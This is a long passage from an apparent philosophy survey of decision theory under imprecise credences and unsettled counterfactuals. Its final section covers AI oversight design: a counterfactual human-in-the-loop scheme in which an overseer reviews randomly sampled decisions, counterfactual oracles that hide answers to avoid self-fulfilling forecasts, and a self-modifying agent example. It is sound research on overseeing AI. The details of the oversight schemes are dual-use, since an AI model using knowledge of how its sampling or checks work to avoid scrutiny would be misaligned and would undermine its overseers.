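Other philosophers defended imprecise credences more directly. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argued that Elga assumes too much about how rational people make sequences of choices, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also found gaps in Elga's argument. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, still endorses Elga's conclusion. The post uses it to dismiss the worry, which depends on imprecise credences, that altruists might never have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. But Elga's conclusion requires every rule for acting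 on imprecise credences to fail, and Elga acknowledged in a correction that his argument does not defeat the worst-value rule.

### Investing for someone who may be you

Williams begins with an indeterminate fact instead of an imprecise credence. A man called Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet, a machine from a thought experiment by Peter van Inwagen. Somebody called Omega will come out, so changed that it is indeterminate whether he is still Alpha. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha invests $100 now. Alpha cares only about himself, and would otherwise spend the $100 on a party.

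| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Alpha knows exactly what the machine will do to him, but it is unsettled whether the result would count as survival, so he has no probability of survival to use in comparing his options. If he did have a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest.

Williams adopts the permissive rule, which allows Alpha to invest or refuse. He adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the share of the sharpenings on which it is best. His reason is partly that Alpha would be treating Omega as another person if he always ignored Omega's interests, and as himself if he always counted them. Neither policy seems to fit a case where it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha.

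Like Elga's agent, Alpha can make a sequence of choices that leaves him worse off. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. Cancelling is worth 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, while keeping the investment is still worth 100 or −100 respectively. Each option is therefore best on one sharpening. But if he invests and then cancels, he ends up 5 worse off than if he had refused at the start, whether or not he is Omega.

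To prevent this, Williams lets the first choice constrain later ones. When Alpha invests, he sets aside the sharpening on which investing was not best. From then on he acts as though he will survive, so he turns down the broker's second offer.

Williams describes two ways to understand this. On the more modest one, Alpha's beliefs stay the same and he keeps a record of which sharpenings his past acts have eliminated. On the bolder one, which Williams calls "mind-making", Alpha comes to believe that he is Omega. Elga's complaint about the poncho seems to apply, since Alpha has no new evidence about the Cabinet. Williams answers that Alpha does have new evidence, because he learns that he invested. If he assumes that he acts rationally, he can infer that investing was the rational choice, and so that he will survive.

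### A reward for waiting

Elga raised another problem for this theory. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 to him, to wait five minutes and choose then. Waiting seems obviously right, because he gives up nothing. But Alpha knows that he will later choose at random, with equal chances of investing and refusing. The value of waiting is therefore

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56 if he is Omega

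0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if he is not

If he is Omega, he could get 100 by investing now, and if he isn't, he could get −90 by refusing now. Waiting is not the best option on either sharpening, so the permissive rule forbids it.

Williams's solution is to assume, on each sharpening, that Alpha will later do what is best on that sharpening. Waiting is then worth 101 on one sharpening and −89 on the other, and it is the best option on both. Mind-making gives a reason for this assumption. If Alpha expects to act rationally, he should expect to invest on the sharpening where he is Omega and to refuse on the other.

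The solution does not apply if the broker instead offers Alpha the same few dollars to settle the matter by a fair coin toss. The values are again 56 and −94, and there is no later choice by Alpha to make assumptions about. So he may wait and choose at random but may not accept the toss, even though every outcome has the same chance either way. Williams finds this "both intriguing and puzzling" but sees no argument that it is wrong.

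The theory also forbids compromise. If it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive, doctors may give either the expensive treatment that would be best for a living patient or no treatment. The theory does not allow them to give a cheap, mediocre treatment, because it is not best on either sharpening. If they were merely uncertain whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might well be the sensible choice.

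Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, defends such arbitrary judgements on the ground that nobody can criticise them from a neutral position. In his example, a voter has drunkenly said something to a candidate, Mary, that is a borderline case of a promise. If the voter chooses Mary's rival, whose policies are much better, anyone who accuses her of breaking a promise has taken a side on a question the facts leave open. Williams accepts that the voter may still feel uneasy, since she could just as easily have judged the other way. He contrasts his theory with a view he draws from Susanna Rinard, on which it is indeterminate what the voter should do, which may be true but doesn't help her choose.

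### Moss on changing one's mind

Moss rejected the binding part of Williams's theory. She held that rationality makes no demands that essentially connect one time with another, so what a person may do now depends only on their present state of mind. Elga used an argument of similar form, about Sally, to defend precise credences. Moss instead kept imprecise credences and gave up the demand for consistency over time.

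The simplest theory of this kind applies the permissive rule to each choice separately, so Alpha may invest and later cancel. Moss also proposed a more demanding account. As Lennertz (2022) explains it, this account ties a decision to the precise credence that a person identifies with, which the person's imprecise credence does not determine. Moss compares this to a moral dilemma, in which someone torn between two duties may side with one and later with the other.

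On this account, if Alpha identifies with the belief that he will survive, he should invest. If, when the broker returns, he identifies with the belief that he will not survive, he should cancel. He ends up worse off than if he had refused at the start, but so does anyone who buys a ticket and then decides not to travel. The account can also explain why refusing both of Elga's bets seems irrational. Elga stipulates that the agent doesn't change her mind about H. If she identifies with the same precise credence throughout, she should accept at least one of the bets, and this follows from her state of mind at each moment.

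Lennertz considers a different rule, which requires a person always to act on the same precise credence, and asks in what sense that credence is not simply hers. Moss can answer, because her account leaves a person free to switch the credence she acts on. But it also implies that someone who switches often can lose money repeatedly without ever being irrational. Such a person would have a practical reason to stop, but Williams thinks she would also be making a mistake.

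### Bales's counterexample

In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) found a problem that arises even in a single choice. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet, and a person called After-Alice will come out. Alice can arrange for After-Alice to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch while Alice's brother Bob receives $100,000. Alice hates Bob and would rather he stayed poor, but if she were watching, a sense of family duty would make her value his money as much as her own. She doesn't care how much money strangers have.

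If After-Alice is Alice, the gift to Bob is best, then the $20,000, then the $1. If After-Alice is a stranger, the gift to Bob is worst, and the $20,000 and the $1 are tied for best because Alice cares about neither. The permissive rule therefore allows her to choose the $1, since it is tied for best on one sharpening. Bales thinks this is absurd, because the $20,000 is at least as good as the $1 on both sharpenings and better on one.

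Williams's rule has a clause that sometimes prevents this: if any option is best on every sharpening, an agent may choose only such an option. The clause doesn't apply in Alice's case, because no option is best on both sharpenings.

The same thing can happen to the builder. Suppose, as in an earlier version of her story, that she has a credence of 0.6 that the strict inspector is away, and that nothing settles who would get the plan if both are at work. She also has an eccentric plan, worth 80 if approved. The lenient inspector would certainly approve it, and the strict one would certainly reject it. The columns show the two ways of settling who would get a plan if both are at work.

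| | The strict inspector would | The lenient inspector would |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plan | 50 | 50 |
| Submit the new plan | 50 | 70 |
| Submit the eccentric plan | 48 | 80 |

The permissive rule allows her to keep the old plan, which is tied for best in the first column. But submitting the new plan would be just as good in that column and better in the second.

Bales offers two solutions and does not choose between them. One, which he calls Modest, keeps the permissive rule but also forbids choosing an option if some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. Like Williams's rule, Modest forbids compromises that are not best on any sharpening.

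The other solution allows compromise. Bales first considers using only his further condition, without requiring that an option be best on some sharpening. He rejects this because of a case in which Bertha will enter the Cabinet in a week. She can take $100 now, have After-Bertha receive $1,000, or have each of them receive $50.01. The split gives her two cents more than taking $100 now if she survives, and $49.99 less if she doesn't. Under his condition, neither alternative rules out the split, but it hardly seems worth choosing.

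He therefore proposes Cardinal Hedging, which adds up an option's values on all the sharpenings and picks the option with the highest total:

OV(O) = Σ V_S(O)

Here V_S(O) is the value of option O on sharpening S. Bertha's totals are $200 for the money now, $150.03 for the split and $1,000 for the later payment, so she should choose the later payment. In the first builder's table, the totals are 100 for the old plan, 90 for the new one and 105 for the cautious revision, so Cardinal Hedging recommends the cautious revision, a compromise that Modest forbids.

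Adding up the values treats all sharpenings as equally important. Bales notes that we could instead give each a weight, and that the sharpening on which After-Alice is Alice might deserve more weight the more alike the two are. The builder has no similar basis for assigning weights, and if she weights the sharpenings equally, the recommended act depends on whether she counts inspectors or minutes of arrival.

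### From indeterminate facts to indeterminate chances

Bales's argument against keeping the old plan also applies to counterfactual chances, because the old plan is worth 50 however we settle those chances, and in that version of the story submitting the new plan is never worth less. Williams's random choice is harder to apply because it requires a definite share of the sharpenings for each act, and the builder has no more basis for such shares than for weights.

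Elga's bets also apply to the builder's case if the bookmaker cancels both when she does not submit the plan. Let H be the claim that the strict inspector gets it. If she submits the plan, the two bets together will bring her 5 whichever inspector opens it, so she has the same reason as anyone else not to refuse both. But if she keeps the plan, nobody could settle an unconditional bet on which inspector *would* have received it, because there is no fact about that.

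This also affects mind-making. If Alpha decides that he is Omega, nothing that happens later can show that he was wrong. But suppose the builder decides that the lenient inspector would get the plan, and submits it. A few minutes later there is a fact about who has it, and she may be mistaken. If she still believes that the lenient inspector has it, she will accept a bet on him at terrible odds, without any evidence. She is then like the person in the poncho who has become sure of rain. Williams's more modest interpretation avoids this problem, because the builder can act consistently without believing anything about the inspector. He also doubts that all kinds of indeterminacy should be treated the same way.

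Another difference is that a single fact, whether Alpha is Omega, fixes the value of all his options. The counterfactual chances for different acts need not be linked this way, because each act has its own closest worlds. Suppose the builder can submit the new plan free, or submit it and pay a fee worth 1 for a receipt she doesn't need. Paying would slightly change when the plan arrived. So on one way of settling what would happen, the plan would go to the strict inspector if she submitted it free and to the lenient one if she paid. Paying the fee is then worth 69, submitting free 20, and keeping the old plan 50.

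If we count this as a sharpening, the permissive rule, the dominance rule and Modest all allow her to pay for a useless receipt. Nothing in the story makes it true that the same inspector would get the plan either way, so we would have to stipulate it. The worst-value rule forbids paying, since paying could leave her with 19 and submitting free is never worth less than 20. Averaging also forbids it, as long as she gives the strict inspector the same weight whether or not she pays.

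## Can chances be settled when outcomes are not? The dispute since 2022

The builder needs one of these rules only because nothing settles her chance of rejection. An untossed coin seems different because its chance of landing heads would be 0.5, even though nothing settles how it would land. Lewis's theory assumes that the chances are settled in every decision, as they seem to be for the coin.

A dispute that began over the word "causal" challenged that assumption. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argued that people should judge an act by the outcomes that would be likely if they did it, and that this differs from judging it by what it would cause.

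### Two rocks and a window

Gallow discusses an example of Hedden's in which you want a window broken, and someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, yours will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, although it would have broken anyway. If a broken window has a value of 10 to you and the effort of throwing has a value of −1, throwing is worth 9 overall and doing nothing is worth 10.

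Hedden accepts that every existing version of causal decision theory correctly advises against throwing here. But he objects that the theory's guiding idea, that an act is good if it is likely to cause good results, seems to favour throwing.

Hedden makes a similar complaint about acts that people value for themselves. Suppose a walk before dinner and cake for dessert are each worth 2 to you. Going for a walk doesn't cause you to go for a walk, so Hedden thinks a properly causal theory would ignore its value. Gallow answers that Lewis's rule evaluates each act together with the circumstances. If your credence that there is cake is 0.5, walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying in is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

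Gallow's main reply distinguishes two causal relations. One holds between particular events and matters for blame. If you throw a rock and it breaks a window, your throw caused the breakage and you are responsible for it. The other is influence. If the window would have broken anyway, whether you threw the rock had no influence on whether it broke. According to Gallow, the "causal" in "causal decision theory" refers to influence. The theory's founders sometimes wrote as if they meant the first relation, but they wrote far more often about what is under a person's influence or control.

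They also used counterfactuals to say what a person influences. Gibbard and Harper had already defended U1, the rule Hedden prefers, and even Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his own theory. Gallow suggests that they kept the name "causal" partly so that philosophers with other accounts of influence could join them.

Gallow's position is stronger, at least as an account of the history. But causal decision theorists do disagree about what to do if outcomes are unsettled. Lewis and Skyrms fell back on settled chances, while Sobel and Joyce allowed that the chances might be unsettled too. Hedden sides with Sobel and Joyce.

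### From doubts about outcomes to doubts about chances

Hedden is inclined to think that outcomes are settled, so that there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. This view has become more popular, partly because of how English speakers negate sentences with "would". Lewis admitted that this usage gives Stalnaker some support. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz re-examine this evidence, which they call an illusion in the title of their paper, *Illusions of Commutativity*.

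Hedden adds that anyone who doubts that outcomes are settled will "also think that sometimes there are no precise chance facts". Gallow quotes this passage and takes him to mean that whenever nothing settles which outcome an act would have, nothing settles the chances of its possible outcomes either. But Hedden says only "sometimes", so the sentence commits him to less than this.

The coin is a counterexample to the stronger claim only if the toss is a chance process. In that case, the chance of heads is 0.5 in all of the closest worlds where somebody tosses the coin, however it lands. If the laws are instead deterministic and leave no room for chances other than 0 and 1, how the coin lands depends on exactly how the thumb flicks it. If the closest worlds contain different flicks, the chance of heads is 1 in some and 0 in others, so it is as unsettled as the outcome. The stronger claim is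 therefore true of deterministic worlds but not of chancy ones.

The inspector case supports the weaker claim, since it leaves both the decision on the builder's plan and the chance of approval unsettled.

In an earlier paper, *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco finds it plausible that either an act would bring about a given set of chances or it would not, because different sets of chances exclude each other. But heads and tails also exclude each other, and that does not settle how an untossed coin would land. Although the chance of rejection has only one value in each world, it can be 0.8 in one of the closest worlds and 0.3 in another.

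### Hedden's two fallbacks

Hedden suggested two rules for people who think that some outcomes are unsettled. One keeps Lewis's U2 but changes the dependency hypotheses, so that each describes, as fully as possible, everything that would be the same whichever act the person chose. For the builder, this includes the inspectors' habits and the morning's traffic, but not a chance of rejection. The old plan then gets its proper value of 50, but the hypothesis doesn't supply the credence she needs to value the new one. Lewis's rule without his subsidiary thesis gives the same result.

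This fallback does prevent one mistake. In an earlier version of the story, the builder treated submitting the plan as evidence that she was in a confident mood, which made submitting seem worth 53 instead of 45. Her mood would be the same whatever she did, so Hedden's hypotheses include it, and the rule values submitting at 45.

There is also a technical difficulty. U2 requires exactly one hypothesis to be true in each world, and Gallow notes that it is a substantial assumption that Hedden's hypotheses meet this condition. The builder's case shows how they might not. Suppose there are just three worlds:

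- Keep: she keeps the old plan.
- Strict: she submits the new plan and the strict inspector gets it.
- Lenient: she submits the new plan and the lenient inspector gets it.

If Keep is actual, the most we can say is that, whatever she did, one of the three worlds would be actual. Now suppose Strict is actual. Lewis held that every world is closer to itself than any other world is. If he was right, the most we can say is that, whatever she did, either Strict or Keep would be actual. By the same reasoning, the hypothesis for Lenient is that either Lenient or Keep would be actual. All three hypotheses are true in Keep, so her credences in them add up to more than 1.

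Hedden could avoid this by saying that Strict and Lenient tie for closest even when one of them is actual. He would have to say the same about heads and tails. Lewis's lists of chances don't have this problem with the coin, because its chance of heads is the same however it lands.

The other fallback uses an imaging function, as Sobel and Joyce did:

U4(A) = Σ P_A(O) × V(O)

U4 sums over outcomes instead of worlds. Gallow proves that this makes no difference as long as each outcome settles everything the person cares about, so U4 is in effect Joyce's U3. U4 therefore gives the builder a value somewhere between 20 and 70.

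### Unsettled or false

Some philosophers draw a more drastic conclusion from chance. According to quantum mechanics, if you jumped, there would be a minute chance that your particles would all tunnel to the moon. Alan Hájek argues that it is therefore false that if you jumped, you would come down, and that most ordinary counterfactuals are false for the same reason. His argument has two premises:

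1. If there would be some chance of your not coming down, then you could fail to come down.
2. "You would come down" and "you could fail to come down" cannot both be true.

A very high chance is not enough to make a counterfactual true. Suppose it were enough, and that a coin has a 0.9999 chance of landing heads on each toss. Then for each toss in a series of a billion, it would be true that the coin would land heads on that toss. It would follow that the coin would land heads every time, but the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^43,431.

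Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, shows that Hájek's two premises, together with some modest principles of logic, have the absurd consequence that nothing has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. To avoid this, Kocurek distinguishes arguments that preserve truth from arguments that preserve settled truth, meaning a chance of 1. "The coin will land heads, and there is a chance that it won't" may be true, but it can never be settled. Similarly, it may be true both that you would come down and that you could fail to, but the two cannot both be settled. Hájek's argument then shows only that "you would come down" is unsettled.

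Kocurek supports this with our judgements about a fair coin that nobody ever tosses.

| If somebody tossed the coin a billion times, | Reasonable credence |
|---|---|
| it would land heads at least once | Almost 1 |
| the chance of its landing heads at least once would be exactly 1 | 0 |
| it could fail to land heads even once | 1 |

If "would" meant "would with a chance of 1", the first two credences should be equal. In another example, two fair coins are left untossed. The chance that both would have landed heads if tossed seems to be 1/4, but the chance that both would have been certain to land heads is 0.

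On Kocurek's account, the chance that the coin would land heads if tossed equals the chance of heads it would have if tossed. Someone who knows that the coin is fair can therefore have a credence of 0.5 in each result. This repairs U1 for the $100 ticket, since buying it is worth −99.5, as it was on Skyrms's rule. Schultheis's version of Skyrms's thesis, on which counterfactuals depend on context, also lets a person be half confident that a fair coin would have landed heads. So settled chances can be coherently combined with unsettled outcomes.

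But when Kocurek calls a counterfactual unsettled, he means that its chance of being true is neither 0 nor 1. "If the builder submitted the plan, the strict inspector would get it" is more radically unsettled, because it has no defined chance. Kocurek's models give each world a single closest world for every act, and they calculate the chance of a counterfactual from the chances of the worlds where it is true. To use such a model, the builder would have to add chances that her story leaves out.

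The post *Kocurek on chance and would* objects more generally that Kocurek's semantics predicts which inferences sound good but does not explain what makes a counterfactual true. Adams had the same worry about Saul and the siege. An explanation might help the builder, since whatever makes counterfactuals true might also indicate how confident she should be in them.

### Updating on one's own act

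Perhaps the builder could find her weights by imagining that she has made up her mind. Andy Egan recommended something like this in 2007. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she thinks she has good aim. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people both murderous and bad at aiming, and if she found herself shooting, she would conclude that she probably had it. Egan thought she should rely on the credence she would then have in "if I shot, I would hit him".

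Fusco points out that this turns causal decision theory into evidential decision theory. The proof goes back to Gibbard and Harper:

1. The credence Mary would have after learning that she does A is P(A □→ S | A), which equals P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A).
2. Where A is true, A □→ S is true exactly when S is.
3. So the credence equals P(S and A) / P(A), which is P(S | A), the weight that evidential decision theory uses.

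Fusco extends the proof to Lewis's counterfactuals about chances. Someone who learns that she has done A should be exactly as confident that the chances would be x if she did A as she is that the chances are x. If she then averages those chances, she again gets P(S | A). An agent who follows Egan's advice would therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem.

A handout by the same author, Fusco's *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, has an example that shows when such reasoning is appropriate. Two coins come from a factory that gives both the same bias, so that each has either a 0.9 chance of landing heads or a 0.1 chance, and you think the two biases equally likely. If you toss the first coin and it lands heads, it probably favours heads, and your credence that the second will land heads should rise to

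(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.82

But if you place the first coin on the table heads up, you learn nothing about the bias, so your credence should stay at 0.5. Deciding what to do is usually more like placing a coin than watching one land.

The builder could calculate a value for submitting the plan by updating on that act. Suppose her credence that she will submit it is 0.4 and, given that she does, her credence that the strict inspector will get it is 0.3. If she keeps the old plan, "if I submitted, the chance of rejection would be 0.8" and "if I submitted, the chance of rejection would be 0.3" are both false. If she submits the new one, one of these statements is true, because the actual world is then the closest world in which she submits. Her credences in the two statements are therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which add up to only 0.4. Once she updates on submitting,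 they become 0.3 and 0.7, and submitting is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 55. But these weights are evidential, and in the version where her mood affects her choice, using them leads her to submit the plan when she should keep the old one.

Fusco considers two replies on behalf of causal decision theorists. They could say that Egan's argument is really the old evidential argument, and reject it as they do in Newcomb's problem. Fusco prefers to question whether people learn such counterfactuals by ordinary updating. Someone who learns that it might rain must have a credence in rain above zero, but conditionalizing can't raise a credence from zero. Perhaps accepting a counterfactual about chances also constrains credences directly. Fusco does not develop this reply in detail, so it is hard to tell whether it would give the builder any weights.

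### Letting the context decide

Hedden's remaining objection to causal decision theory involves a strange pair of bets. Let Q be the claim that the past and the laws of nature together determine that you will take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +1 | −10 |
| Bet B | +10 | −1 |

If you take A, Q is almost certainly true and you win 1. If you take B, Q is false and you lose 1. Hedden thinks causal decision theorists have to recommend B, because it pays 9 more in each column and nobody can influence the past or the laws.

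Gallow replies that nobody can take B while Q is true, so there is no real payoff of 10 to compare. He adds that someone may have no influence over either of two things and still influence whether both happen, so Q might be under your influence even if the past and the laws are not. For example, you might be able to send two photons in either of two states towards a filter. In either state, each photon has a 50% chance of passing. But the chance that both pass is 41% in one state, where the photons tend to behave alike, and 9% in the other, where they tend to behave differently.

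The recommendation of Lewis's rule depends on how the closest worlds differ from ours. If they share our past but contain a small violation of our laws of nature, A is worth 11c − 10 and B is worth −1, where c is your credence that you will take A. The rule then recommends A only if c is above 9/11. U1 makes the same recommendation, so Hedden's own theory does no better.

In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara argues that closeness between possible worlds depends on context. It can be right to say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are discussing modern weapons or Caesar's own. McNamara represents a context by the questions that matter in it, and requires the closest worlds to agree with the actual world about the answers. The answers must be causally independent of the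 act, and every answer must be compatible with every option. Q is incompatible with taking B, so we cannot hold it fixed. We then compare a gain of 1 with a loss of 1, and you should take A.

McNamara discusses an example of Joyce's which suggests that context may not also settle how another person would respond. A man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, and he smashes the windscreens of people who refuse. A new windscreen costs $100. If you held fixed whether he will smash yours, refusing would look $10 better either way. But his response depends on what you do, so you can hold fixed only what explains it, such as whether he is a villain.

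The builder can hold fixed how strict each inspector is and, if there is a rota, who is on duty. But in the original story, which inspector gets the plan depends on how she submits it. If her colleagues talked a lot about the strict inspector, "it would probably be rejected" might sound true, but their talk would give her no reason to expect him to get the plan.

McNamara allows that several orderings of worlds by closeness may fit the same context, and spreads the agent's credence over them. The method is like drawing worlds from an urn without putting them back. The first world drawn is the actual one, the next is the closest to it, and so on, with the chance of drawing each world in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Take the three worlds from before, with credences of 0.6 in Keep, 0.12 in Strict and 0.28 in Lenient. If Keep comes out first, the chance that Strict comes out before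 Lenient is 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. The builder's credence that the strict inspector would get the plan if she submitted it is therefore

0.12 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.3

Her credence that the lenient inspector would get the plan is 0.7, so the weights now add up to 1 without her updating on the act. McNamara assumes deterministic laws and leaves chancy ones for later work. To fit that assumption, suppose that the strict inspector rejects every such plan and the lenient one approves them all, which makes submitting worth 70.

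The figure of 0.3 is just her credence that the strict inspector will get the plan, given that she submits it. McNamara acknowledges that the theory agrees with evidential decision theory whenever the context allows every ordering of the worlds. The builder can avoid this agreement by holding her mood fixed, but only if the context makes her mood relevant. With the earlier figures for her mood and these two predictable inspectors, submitting is worth 66 if nobody has raised the question of her mood, but 50, the same as keeping the old plan, if somebody has. A causal decision theorist should find this troubling, because the builder cannot influence her mood in either case.

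In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a standard that does not depend on which questions people have raised. It rates an option by the probability of a good outcome in worlds where the person takes that option and everything her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. This automatically holds the builder's mood fixed. But each inspector receives the plan in some of these worlds, and the person deciding still has to choose how much weight to give each.

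## AI systems that act on what an overseer would say, 2015 to 2026

An AI system that trades shares thousands of times a day cannot wait for a person to approve each purchase, but its designers may still want it to buy only what its overseer would have approved. In almost every case nobody asks her, and there may be no fact about how she would have answered.

### Choosing a counterfactual

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that a system's designers must decide how it works out what would happen, as well as give it the right preferences. In one of their examples, a system that follows causal decision theory will soon play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as in Bonanno's version, so each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The system can rewrite its own decision rule before or after it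 is copied.

Before the copying, a rewrite that made the system cooperate would make the copy cooperate too, so the system would get 2 instead of 1. Afterwards, a rewrite would no longer affect the copy, and cooperating would lower the system's payoff by 1 whatever the copy did. The system therefore leaves its rule alone, and both players get 1. Its preferences are the same at both times, but the counterfactuals differ. A causal decision theorist can reply that the advice ought to change because the system's influence has changed. But the designers still have to build in some method for constructing counterfactuals, and Soares and Fallenstein complain that causal decision theory does not fully specify one. For example, it leaves open which part of a machine made of transistors counts as "the action".

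An instruction to suppose that something is false leaves similar choices open. For example, a journalist testifying at a murder trial might blurt out that the accused took part in a gang fight, and the judge might tell the jury to disregard this. A juror, or a program in her place, should then reason as if the accused had not been in the fight. Writers on AI safety distinguish four ways to do this.

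| Counterfactual | What the juror does | What she then has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sets "he was in the fight" to false, ignores whatever led up to it, and keeps all her observations | Why the journalist and the judge spoke as they did |
| Evidential | Treats "he was not in the fight" as new evidence | The same, and also earlier signs such as his gang tattoo |
| Closest world | Imagines a world with no fight, no testimony about it and no tattoo | Nothing |
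| Closest model | Reasons as a juror who knew nothing of the fight would | Nothing |

The first two methods can distort the verdict. Suppose the juror's credence in a conspiracy to frame the accused is 1 in 10,000. She thinks conspirators would certainly arrange such testimony, and that without them a journalist would describe a fight the accused was not in only one time in a thousand. Once she sets the fight to false, her credence in a conspiracy should be

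0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 0.09

A conspiracy would be a reason to acquit, so the juror would be treating the judge's instruction as evidence of innocence. The closest-world method avoids this, but it needs a measure of closeness. The closest-model method is useful if the juror is an old friend of the accused who watched the fight, since she would otherwise have to imagine away much of what she knows. The right method depends on the purpose of the instruction, which here is a fair trial.

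Supposing that an overseer had given her opinion can cause the same trouble. If people usually ask her about a purchase only after an alarm, supposing that somebody asked her suggests that there was an alarm.

### The counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano proposed a scheme that gives every consultation a harmless explanation. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an entry on an online reference site, describes the steps:

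1. Whenever the system needs a judgement, it tosses a biased coin that lands heads with a small chance, say 0.001%.
2. If the coin lands heads, the system sends the details to a human, who gives her judgement, perhaps long after the system has acted.
3. If the coin lands tails, the system does not consult her.
4. In both cases, the system predicts what she would say given that the coin lands heads, and acts on that prediction.

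The overseer would review about ten decisions out of a million. She could spend hours on each review, so her judgements might be better than those of someone who had to approve every decision as it came up.

The prediction in the last step does not depend on closest worlds, because heads is an event with a known chance, 0.001%, as long as the system does not know how the coin lands. If the system's credence that the coin will land heads and the overseer will approve is 0.0007%, its credence in approval given heads is 0.0007% / 0.001% = 0.7. Unlike taking the medicine, which was evidence of a disease, heads is not evidence of anything else, because the coin shares no cause with the purchase or the overseer's mood.

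Other ways of selecting cases lack this advantage. Suppose half of all purchases have a flaw that the staff can see but the system cannot. The overseer approves 90% of sound purchases and 40% of flawed ones. If the staff refer only flawed purchases to her, a system that learns from her answers will always predict a 0.4 probability of approval. With a random draw, it will learn the correct probability for a purchase that may or may not be flawed, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

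The scheme requires a random draw that the system cannot predict. If the system knew that the coin would land tails, its credence in heads would be zero and its prediction conditional on heads would be undefined. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares the scheme to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Under the scheme, the overseer labels a random sample of the system's real decisions, chosen only after the system has made them. If the system cannot predict the sample, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases she labels and the rest, so a system that does well on the labelled cases should also do well on the others.

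The scheme also requires the system to actually consult the overseer from time to time, because otherwise she may forget what she is supposed to do, and because the system needs examples to learn from. Christiano thought that a sophisticated system might need very few examples. For example, someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them. A weaker system would have to consult her regularly.

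*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that a system can fail to learn what other actions would do when it learns from records in which some choices never vary. Suppose a machine's next state is A × s + B × a, where s is its present state and a is the action, and the operator always chooses a = 2s. If the next state is always 3s, the records fit both A = 1, B = 1 and A = 3, B = 0. For an action of 0, however, the first pair predicts s and the second predicts 3s. In the paper's experiment, models trained without random variation in the actions predicted the results of the usual actions accurately and those of other actions badly. A little variation made the right answer recoverable in principle, but hard to estimate well. The experiment did not involve overseers, but a coin that hardly ever lands heads could cause a similar problem.

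The loop does not automatically solve the inspector case. Suppose two supervisors share the reviewing, with the same chances of rejection as the two inspectors, and nothing settles which of them would pick up a query. Then the chance of rejection is unsettled even given heads. But the designer, unlike the builder, controls where queries go. She can add a second draw that gives each query an equal chance of going to either supervisor, which makes that chance 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. This sets up a new arrangement rather than revealing who would have answered under the old one, and by choosing equal shares she decides how much each supervisor's judgement should count.

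### Forecasts that change what they describe

Designers have used a similar device for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. A forecast can make itself true, for example if investors sell a company's shares because an oracle said the price would fall. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a "counterfactual oracle" that occasionally hides its answer from everyone. It always gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. The paper also proposes a version that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning. This version needs no actual random draw, because the designer stipulates in the model that nobody reads the answer.

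Randomly hiding one oracle's answer can leave the influence of other oracles' answers in place. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes a hypothetical case in which several groups each run an oracle and use separate random draws to decide when to hide its answer. When one group hides its oracle's answer, the others still publish theirs, so the first oracle learns what happens when people read the other forecasts, not what happens when they read none. To prevent this, the groups would have to share a single draw.

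Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises a more basic objection. A forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes a situation that its reader knows is not the actual one. Heitzig wants the oracle to forecast what will happen once people know the forecast, but more than one forecast may be correct in this sense. If a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, either 0.1 or 0.9 might prove correct, because the low answer could scare investors away and the high one could attract them. To avoid leaving the choice to the oracle, Heitzig has it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

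Suppose the company has a 0.3 chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, and a chance of 0.2 + 0.6p if the oracle announces p. Announcing 0.3 would make the chance 0.38, and announcing 0.38 would make it about 0.43. Repeating this brings the figure closer to 0.5, and announcing 0.5 would make the chance exactly 0.5. Heitzig proves that, under a mild assumption about how people react, the smallest suitable interval runs from the starting figure to this limit, here from 0.3 to 0.5. Like the builder, the founder still needs a rule for acting on an interval.

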